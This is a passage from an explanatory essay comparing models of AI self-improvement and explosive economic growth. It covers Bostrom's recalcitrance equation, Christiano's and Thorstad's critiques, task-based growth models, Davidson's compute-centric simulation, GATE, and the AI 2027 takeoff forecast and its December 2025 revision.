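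Once the AI does almost all the work, Bostrom sets O equal to I. With suitable units, the result then depends entirely on R:

- if R = 1, then dI/dt = I and growth is exponential
- if R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I² and there is a finite-time singularity
- if R = I, then dI/dt = 1 and growth is linear

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman writes these as special cases of the equation with an exponent p. Recalcitrance R is related to intelligence I by R = I^(1−p), so p determines how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows. The model accounts for self-improvement through optimization power, O, and includes all effects of software, hardware and data in R. It doesn't include nanotechnology.

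Bostrom's own example begins before the AI contributes much. A team of constant size doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months. Since equal effort brings larger and larger absolute gains, R must be falling as 1/I. Bostrom then adds the AI's own work. Set I = 1 at "crossover", the point where it contributes as much as the team. The equation becomes

dI/dt = c·(1 + I)·I

where c is the growth rate from before, (ln 2)/18 per month. Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. This is the same equation that Moravec reached in 1999 for people and computers working together, with intelligence in place of computing speed, and the singularity again comes exactly one doubling time after crossover.

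Now keep the team, the starting intelligence and the initial growth rate the same, and change only the assumption about what happens to R after crossover:

| Recalcitrance after crossover | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| rises as I | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes months in every row, so early measurements would only slowly reveal which case holds. The thousandfold rise takes from a year and a half to 2,000 years. Bostrom's singularity therefore follows from the curve he assumed for R. He supported that curve by comparing it to the combined effect of Moore's law and software advances, though he recognised that the resources going into chips had also grown.

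He also gave reasons to think that recalcitrance would be low around the human level. A project might buy far more hardware, its AI might quickly read everything people have written, or one last insight might make all the other parts work. *Superintelligence 6* replies that an AI able to read so quickly would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of online text, so they have already used much of that gain. Hardware purchases and reading are one-time gains, but the conclusion needs recalcitrance to stay low all the way from crossover to superintelligence.

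Crossover may be hard to reach. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, this saves 0.05% of that working time. The feedback is strong only if a product improves nearly everything its makers do.

An AI could also trade for some of what it needs. In Hoffman's model, the AI divides its effort between improving its software, S, and earning money to buy hardware, H, and its intelligence is S^a·H^b. If a and b are both 0.6, doubling either software or hardware alone raises intelligence by about 50%, but doubling both multiplies it by 2.3. The two inputs together produce a singularity, even though each has diminishing returns. If a and b are both 0.4, doubling both inputs multiplies intelligence by only 1.7, and each further doubling takes longer than the last. These results assume that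 the AI can buy as much hardware as it can pay for, without waiting for anyone to make it.

### Christiano's test

Christiano expected AI to speed up growth enormously, but in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he doubted that the speedup would start suddenly. Many groups compete to build useful AI, and a slightly worse version is usually easier to build. So before there is AI that is excellent at improving AI, there should be AI that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using it. AI should therefore visibly affect the economy well before any explosion.

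This reasoning is behind his test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, already far faster than any growth the world economy has sustained.

If output follows the hyperbolic curve with p = 2, the last four-year doubling ends four years before the singularity, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before it. So the takeoff counts as slow, even though the formula goes to infinity. If AI systems instead start at 0.01% of world output and double their production every month, they match the rest of the economy after about 13 months, and world output doubles within a year with almost no warning. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed largely about how much of the economy would depend on AI when the feedback became strong.

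Because the test is based on world output, it can also miss a period when AI improves very quickly but output hardly changes. This could happen if a company used its best systems only for its own research, or if regulation slowed their adoption elsewhere. Christiano's argument depends on people putting mediocre AI to use soon after they build it.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may reach human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, so he thinks defenders of the intelligence explosion usually need faster-than-exponential growth sustained over several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

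Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so AI systems doing research would face it too. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives an example of feedback that is too weak. A company with manufacturing costs of $10 million a year spends $5 million on research that makes production 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs almost 17 years to recover the cost of the research.

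Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as with Solomonoff's doublings. Tom Davidson, who studies models of AI takeoff, asks how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress speeds up. Researchers can try to measure this number to test Thorstad's objection.

Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If an algorithm has ten equally slow parts and nine become infinitely fast, the whole runs only ten times as fast. Sandberg had earlier listed seven possible bottlenecks, including investment, experiments and the speed of light, and IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* responds to them. Bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt a singularity but a weaker one to doubt a hard takeoff, because research at ten times the old pace would still be very fast.

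Thorstad adds that chips are approaching physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. This argument applies mainly to intelligence explosions driven by hardware. Algorithms must have limits too, but transistor size gives little indication of where they are.

Finally, he argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Exponentially more computation has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence because the Elo scale is logarithmic, but the general point is a serious problem for Bostrom. His equation uses I for both the capacity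 that doubles every 18 months and the AI's contribution to research, and these need not rise together.

Thorstad also criticizes Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Keeping it going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort, and Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising. The effort per doubling of computing power did rise, but Bostrom's R is the effort per unit of computing power. Computing power rose about three millionfold over those 43 years, so the effort per unit must have fallen more than 100,000-fold, only slightly slower than Bostrom assumed.

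An eighteenfold increase in research over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Leaving aside the time needed to build factories, chip progress run by AI would therefore accelerate if each doubling of computing power raised the AI's research output by more than roughly 14%. Bostrom assumed that each doubling would raise it by 100%. If each doubling adds a fixed amount of research output, the percentage gain will eventually fall below 14%, and progress will slow as Thorstad expects. Scores in chess and weather forecasting don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because they don't measure research.

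## Automated research in models of economic growth

Economists had an equation for research long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and Ord notes that several recent models of self-improving AI start from it:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work and is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people working at once make progress only twice as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The same researchers raise technology by the same percentage every year if β is 0, but by the same absolute amount if β is 1, so the percentage keeps falling in that case.

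If the number of researchers stays fixed, this becomes dA/dt = k·A^p, with p = 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above zero. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to exponential growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers. If research effort grows by n% a year, technology eventually grows by r·n% a year, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. When r is one third, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%.

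### How much harder ideas get

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured the decline in research productivity. They found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving by roughly 35% a year. In percentage terms, each researcher therefore achieved only an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. Across the US economy, research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen.

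Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the returns to research effort, r, were far above 1 for chips and far below 1 for the whole US economy. Effort on chips grew by about 7% a year and produced 35% growth, so r was about 5. For the economy, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a value of about 0.32 from the same study.

### A million years of growth

Growth has sped up before, and the usual explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas. Michael Kremer described this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). For most of history, better technology mainly let the land feed more people, and more people had more ideas. Kremer found that the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to its size for most of the last million years, which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2.

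He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, the larger regions had denser populations and more advanced technology than the smaller ones. This fits the theory, although Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of jumps in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his fit, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world as a whole has not yet reached. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to days or weeks. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) instead fitted a hyperbola with random variation to world output since 10,000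 BC. His simulated economies became infinite at a median date of 2047.

One problem is that the acceleration stopped. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated the population curve and calculated that it would reach infinity on 13 November 2026.

The old data are also poor. The world's population in 5000 BC, for example, can only be estimated, and Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that most of the early figures are little better than guesses. The more reliable recent figures might show only a single acceleration, around the Industrial Revolution. If so, there is no long hyperbolic trend for AI to resume.

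Erdil and Besiroglu accept that people can reasonably disagree about the data, but they think the theory also explains the slowdown. Once richer families had fewer children, higher output no longer made the population grow faster. AI could restore this feedback, because an economy can spend its output on building more AI workers. This argument depends less on ancient population figures than on whether AI can do the work.

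### Tasks and weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) examines what happens if AI takes over work gradually. It divides production into many tasks, each done by people until it is automated and by machines after that. Automation matters because an economy can keep building more machines, while the number of workers in the model is fixed.

The result depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. If X is the amount done of each task, total output is

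Y = (average of X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, every task is essential. A restaurant with unlimited food and one waiter can't serve unlimited meals.

Take ten equally important tasks with σ = 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and output is 1 divided by the average of 1/X. If X starts at 1 for every task, output is also 1. Now let AI multiply nine of the tasks and leave the tenth alone:

| Increase in the nine automated tasks | Total output |
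|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 |
| unlimited | 10 |

Going from a hundredfold improvement to an infinite one hardly matters, because the tenth task already limits output. The cap is higher if the people who did the other nine tasks can all move to the tenth. They then do ten times as much of it, and output can reach 100. With a different σ, the same 90% automation gives very different caps:

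| σ | Cap if workers stay where they are | Cap if all of them move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 215 | 2,150 |
| 1 | none | none |

Automated tasks also shrink as a share of GDP, because their prices fall faster than the quantity people buy rises. Spending shifts to whatever is essential and still hard to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming, for example, has become much more productive, and its share of national income has shrunk towards zero.

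Research also consists of tasks, so it has its own weak links. Suppose AI automates half of all research tasks and no more. The same researchers can concentrate on the other half, which gives technology a boost, but in the long run growth returns to its old rate. If AI instead automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. Growth becomes permanently faster but stays exponential.

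### When growth explodes

With σ below 1, an explosion in this model requires AI to automate every task. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. If machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises forever, but output is finite at every date. If machines do all the research, output can become infinite in finite time, a true singularity, even if people still produce the goods. In the simple case without duplicated work, this happens when β is below 1, or equivalently when r is above 1. The chip figures meet that condition easily, but the figures for the whole economy do not.

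The requirement is easier to meet when AI automates both research and production, because the economy can then reinvest its output in more machines and more AI workers. Suppose that doubling all of these, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by 2^α. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic if

r + α > 1

If twice as many factories and workers produce twice as much, α is 1 and any positive r is enough. With r = 0.32, α only has to be above 0.68. A shortage of land, energy or minerals could push α lower. Economic growth can therefore explode even when research alone would not cause an explosion, although this may take much longer because people or machines have to build the new capital.

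Growth can explode without full automation only if tasks substitute for one another more easily. When σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires AI to automate a large enough share of the tasks in both production and research. With β at about 3, as in the US figures, the threshold is roughly three quarters of the tasks in each. When σ is above 1, researchers are no longer essential, and ordinary investment can produce an explosion without new automation. Aghion and colleagues take the absence of such an explosion so far as a reason to think σ is below 1.

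### Nordhaus's tests

If an explosion were approaching gradually, economic statistics should show signs of it. William Nordhaus looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). In his model, the outcome depends on whether information technology can replace other inputs. If it can, the share of income spent on computers and other capital should rise as they get cheaper, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster.

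Most of his tests were negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that the threshold would be about a century or more away.

Later figures are mixed. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, though this share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that the share of output that goes to computers has remained at only a few per cent despite the enormous growth in computing.

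These tests give a reason to doubt that a singularity was near in 2015, but they give poor early warning. With σ below 1, most of the growth comes when AI automates the last tasks. Suppose AI automates 1% of today's tasks every year, σ is 0.5 and workers move freely to the remaining tasks. Output then grows by about 3% a year for the first fifty years, which would look ordinary in the statistics, by 8% a year for the next forty, and by 67% a year for the nine after that.

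### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AI and growth defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. He argued that AI able to replace workers could restore the old feedback between output and ideas. He tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

Erdil and Besiroglu gave a somewhat higher estimate, "about as likely as not", under a similar condition. One of their arguments doesn't depend on automated research, because it assumes no technological progress and is based only on how cheaply an economy could add AI workers. They estimated that hardware doing as much computation as a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that cost, an economy that saved 20% of its income could grow by 30% a year.

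This estimate depends heavily on the figure used for a brain's computation, 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the true figure is ten times higher, each worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its income. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. On the other hand, hardware was getting cheaper, and AI software might eventually need less computation than a brain does.

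They then considered nine objections and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own. The more serious ones were these:

- **Scarce resources.** Land, energy or the time needed to build things may limit growth. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, so they saw room for at least a hundredfold expansion. China has grown by 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its fastest, which is half the required rate.
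- **Regulation.** Governments might restrict AI, but the gains would give them and their rivals strong reasons not to. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery, and smugglers took it abroad anyway.
- **Slow automation.** Some tasks, especially physical ones, may take decades longer than others. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread evenly over eighty years would still be growth of only 12% a year.
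- **Unreliable AI.** If people can't trust AI systems, they may keep humans in important roles. With 25% of tasks left to people and σ at one third, output rises only eightfold. That is enough for 30% growth only if the whole gain comes within eight years.

The first answer shows that physical limits are far away, but not how fast anyone can approach them. Even with plentiful sunlight, for example, someone still has to build the solar panels. The ratings are also judgements rather than results of the model. Nine obstacles that are each unlikely could together make failure likely, though Erdil and Besiroglu point out that many of them depend on the same unknowns, such as σ, and so tend to be serious or harmless together.

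### Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion

Computing power is about 100 million times cheaper than in the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports these figures as part of Charles Jones's argument for patience about AI's effects on growth. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have turned this argument into a model in which AI gradually automates both production and research.

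They first calculate what unlimited automation of one part of the economy would be worth. If that part receives a share s of all income and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Paid work that someone could do at a computer is perhaps a third of the economy, and doing all of it for free would raise output by only 18% with their preferred σ of 0.3.

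The 18% estimate assumes that nothing else changes, but the millions of office workers who would lose their jobs could do other work. If they were equally valuable in their new work, the gain would be nearly 80%. That is probably too optimistic, since an accountant can't immediately replace an electrician or a machine, but 18% is too low for the long-run effect.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation continue, with each new idea making further automation easier. They run two versions of the model. When machines keep improving at the average historical rate for US business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If even 3% of tasks can never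 be automated, income stays finite in both versions, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people become more productive.

Even the fast version is slow compared with a hard takeoff, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated since 1950, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their main calculation implies that machines have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. The paper is also preliminary.

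The choice of σ matters just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu consider values from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital can replace labour by taking over a whole task, even if the tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. The value for tasks could therefore be well below the value those studies measure for capital and labour. Nobody has a good direct measurement of the value for tasks in an economy where AI does most of the work.

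Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over growth to these weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones thinks growth could explode, "but slowly". The two sides agree on much of the mechanism and differ mainly on how soon AI will automate the last few tasks. Past automation is a weak guide to that timing if AI can learn new tasks without a new machine for each.

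Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, because someone who breaks one essential link can damage the whole chain. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at programming might add little to national income but still help an attacker bring down the financial system.

### More workers or better minds

In these models, self-improvement comes from automated research and capital accumulation. Like Solomonoff's model, their main equations treat AI systems as extra workers and leave out gains in intelligence. Erdil and Besiroglu list the economic value of superhuman intelligence as an open question. As a rough guess, they suggest a brain twice as large might be worth four times as much, but warn that this could be quite naive.

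Aghion and colleagues sketch a superintelligence in one example. They give cognitive and physical tasks separate levels of productivity and let cognitive productivity improve itself, using the same equation with p above 1, so intelligence reaches a singularity. Because physical tasks are still essential, output explodes only if the superintelligence can also keep finding better ways to do them. The model therefore allows a hard takeoff in intelligence with only a modest direct effect on the economy.

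The chapter mentions nanotechnology in one sentence, as something that might one day automate all manufacturing. In the model, this would automate a large group of physical tasks, but it would not necessarily remove the last weak link. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient. A superintelligence could build better power stations, but the laws of thermodynamics would still limit their efficiency.

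## Simulations of a whole takeoff, from 2023

Jones and Tonetti estimated the future pace of automation from its past pace. Another group of models calculates that future pace from the computing power that goes into AI. In these models, AI also speeds up the research that produces its successors.

### Davidson's compute-based model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies could profitably make the change within a year and enough chips exist to replace everyone who does the task. Automating 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

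The model assumes that people could have trained human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020 if they had had enough computing power. Better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. The central quantity is therefore effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. At each time step, the simulation does the following:

1. It multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the computation that a dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software. This gives the effective compute of that run.
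2. It converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
3. It gives those tasks to AI systems, moves people to the remaining ones, and calculates how much research gets done and how much the economy produces.
4. It uses Jones's research equation to work out how much chips and software improve, and it raises spending.
5. It repeats the process with the new values.

The feedback comes from steps 3 and 4. Step 3 uses the task model from growth economics, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about two thirds. If AI automates half of all research tasks, research at least doubles, and with unlimited AI workers it rises eightfold. Some tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold and chip research about a hundredfold. For software research,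 the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments.

In step 4, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of the computation that a dollar buys and about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Spending rises faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, which is when Davidson expects the world to "wake up" to AI's value. Developers then roughly triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run each year, until that share reaches a limit.

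The compute gap is the extra effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, and he considers anything from ten to 100 million plausible. In his central scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks after a training run equivalent to 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after one equivalent to 10³⁶.

The evidence for this factor is indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train its language model GPT-3 as to train GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the factor about 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only about 100. If the hardest tasks require training on projects that last months instead of seconds, the factor could be more than 100,000.

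| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough estimate, with people doing all the research | 8 |
| Full simulation, with people doing all the research | 12 |
| Full simulation, with AI helping | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Help from AI shortens the period from twelve years to five. The median across simulations is even lower because some use smaller gaps, and because AI may automate AI research before the rest of the economy. The period lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years in the middle 80% of simulations. Periods under a year mostly occur when the gap is small and developers can quickly move many chips into one training run, or when AI has already automated much of AI research by the start of the period. A very fast result in this model can therefore come largely from spending.

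If full automation always needs 10³⁶ operations, a larger gap also makes human-level AI arrive sooner, even though the period from 20% to 100% automation is longer. AI can do 20% of tasks after a smaller training run, so it starts to help with research earlier.

This period ends with human-level AI, where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson studied the next stage least and made only a rougher estimate of it, but he expected superintelligence in less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would increase the research effort more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. He thought software progress would then probably keep accelerating on its own for a while, although slow experiments or training runs lasting months might prevent this. The model thus describes a gradual approach to human-level AI, probably followed by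 a hard takeoff.

The simulation leaves out training data, sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. Davidson adjusted for these by judgement, keeping the median at three years but putting the chance of less than a year at slightly over 20%. His full *Takeoff speeds report* adds that regulation and other obstacles could spread the economic effects over decades.

### GATE and the choice of investment

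Davidson set the growth of spending by hand. *GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that had written the code for his simulation, calculates it instead. An imaginary planner controls the world economy and, in the basic version, foresees the future. The planner divides output between consumption, chips, chip research, software research and other capital to maximise the total value of present and future consumption.

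The investment produces effective compute, which the planner splits between training AI and running it. Training a larger model lets AI do more kinds of task, while running more copies provides more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. Both raise output, and the planner can reinvest part of the increase.

GATE has the same kind of compute gap as Davidson's model. Across the gap, every tenfold rise in effective compute automates an equal share of tasks. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and almost nothing is automated at the start, each tenfold rise automates about another quarter of all tasks. Letting a model work for longer can partly replace a larger training run. Under one setting, a hundred times as much computation per task has the same effect as ten times as much training. This substitution is limited, so AI still can't do some tasks until someone trains a bigger model.

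The planner can't build up computing power instantly, because chips cost more the faster the economy buys them. If the constants in the cost formula, a and χ (chi), are 1 and 3, buying as many chips in a year as already exist costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip. Buying three times the existing stock costs seven times the normal price. About 30% of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete every year. Software improvements spread faster, because a better algorithm can run on every existing chip, while a better chip design affects only new ones.

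For software efficiency, S, which starts at 1, the equation is

(dS/dt)/S = θ·I^λ·S^(−β)·(1 − log S/log S_max)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency. I is spending on software research, θ (theta) sets the pace, and λ and β have the same meaning as in Jones's equation. The last factor slows progress as software approaches its maximum efficiency, S_max. If software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient, this factor halves the growth rate by the time software is 100 times as efficient. If the limit is a trillion times, the factor cuts the rate by only a sixth at that point.

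Kokotajlo and Lifland, two forecasters, criticised this part of GATE in 2025. They thought its default ceiling of 10,000 was far too low, and pointed out that the ceiling in Davidson's model is a trillion. They also disagreed with using money as the input to research. In Davidson's model, better software immediately provides more AI researchers, who can work on software. In GATE, a fixed research budget buys the same effort however cheap AI researchers become, unless the user chooses a lower β to compensate. Better software there must first raise output, which gives the planner more to invest.

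Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have defended the emphasis on the wider economy, arguing that research explains only about 20% of labour productivity growth and that most of AI's value will come from widespread use. Their argument is a good reason to include investment when forecasting economic growth, but a weaker reason to leave out the direct loop when asking about a hard takeoff, because a company could use its AI to improve software long before the economy had grown much. GATE's developers don't claim that it predicts well near or after full automation.

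### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional AI company. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) provided the figures for the scenario's fastest period, which Davidson had treated only briefly. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that computing power for training would then stop growing, and estimated how long it would take to reach superintelligence through better software.

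| Milestone | Ability | Research speed-up | Human research needed to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | matches the best engineer at coding for AI research, 30 times as fast and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, or none (15% chance) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | matches the best researcher at all AI research, with the same speed and many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
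| Superintelligent AI researcher | is further above the best researcher than the best is above the median, by a factor of two | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | has a similar lead over the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

A speed-up of 25 means that a week of software research with AI achieves as much as 25 weeks without it. The step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher would take people 19 years. It would take nine months at a constant speed-up of 25 and four weeks at 250. Since the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during the step, it takes about three and a half months. The whole takeoff lasts about a year, but the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

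The speed-ups rest mostly on judgement. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about a hundred times faster but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. They then guessed how much the extra coding would help in other ways, such as by concentrating computing power on the best project (1.5 to 3 times), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) and wasting fewer of them (1.2 to 2). The combined estimate was a speed-up of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5 and called "just a guess".

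A similar calculation for the superhuman AI researcher gave a speed-up of 417, which they thought was too high. They preferred two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. One started from their estimate that researchers working 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress only seven times as fast. The other started from estimates by five current or former employees of leading AI companies of the effect of having 30 fast copies of every colleague. The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best.

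The 2.5 came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the superintelligent AI researcher would repeat this improvement twice, which multiplied the speed-up by 3.25², or roughly 10, from 25 to 250. Differences between people are some evidence that better researchers would help, but much weaker evidence that the same multiplier applies repeatedly above the human range.

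The estimates of human research time also depend heavily on guesses. The 19-year figure is based on a guess that people would need five years to get from an AI as good as a median researcher to one as good as the best. If they needed ten, the 19 years would become 60, and the AI would take about eleven months for the step instead of three and a half. The five-year guess also implies returns to research, r, of about 4, whereas Davidson's estimate at the time was 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that measures of efficiency miss abilities that older algorithms could not reach with any amount of computing power.

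They asked professional forecasters how long the first two steps would take. The forecasters estimated about half a year and one year, compared with about 0.3 years each in the simulation. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to the forecast that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement, because there was too little evidence to do otherwise.

### Criticism and the December 2025 model

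A common objection, which Thorstad raised, is that the slowest part of research will be a bottleneck for the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI can also choose better experiments. If researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, progress doubles even when experiments run no faster. This answers the objection in its simple form, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. They believed that AI could eventually become at least a thousand times better than people at choosing experiments, but nobody has evidence close to that range.

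Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what a 2,500-fold speed-up would require. AI might choose experiments ten times as well and learn five times as much from each. The remaining factor of 50 would have to come from fewer bugs, smaller experiments and other savings. According to the essay, such gains could multiply in principle, but even researchers with unusually good taste still work largely by trial and error.

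The pseudonymous writer titotal criticised the separate forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. That forecast extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. One version assumed that each doubling comes sooner than the last. This assumption can matter more than the currently measured horizon. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at a second or an hour.

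AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records that Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback, which moved the dates back somewhat. He also added an analysis of how much this assumption mattered. The forecasters kept the assumption in their later work, arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. But this doesn't show that the acceleration has started, or that it follows this particular curve.

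AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both forecasts with a single simulation. It has three stages, in which AI automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Computing power grows throughout, but a shortage of it for experiments can slow research.

With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from assuming AI would contribute less to research before that point. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. A programming error had also exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added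 about a year.

The new model also calculates research taste instead of assigning a speed-up to each milestone. It combines three estimates: how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

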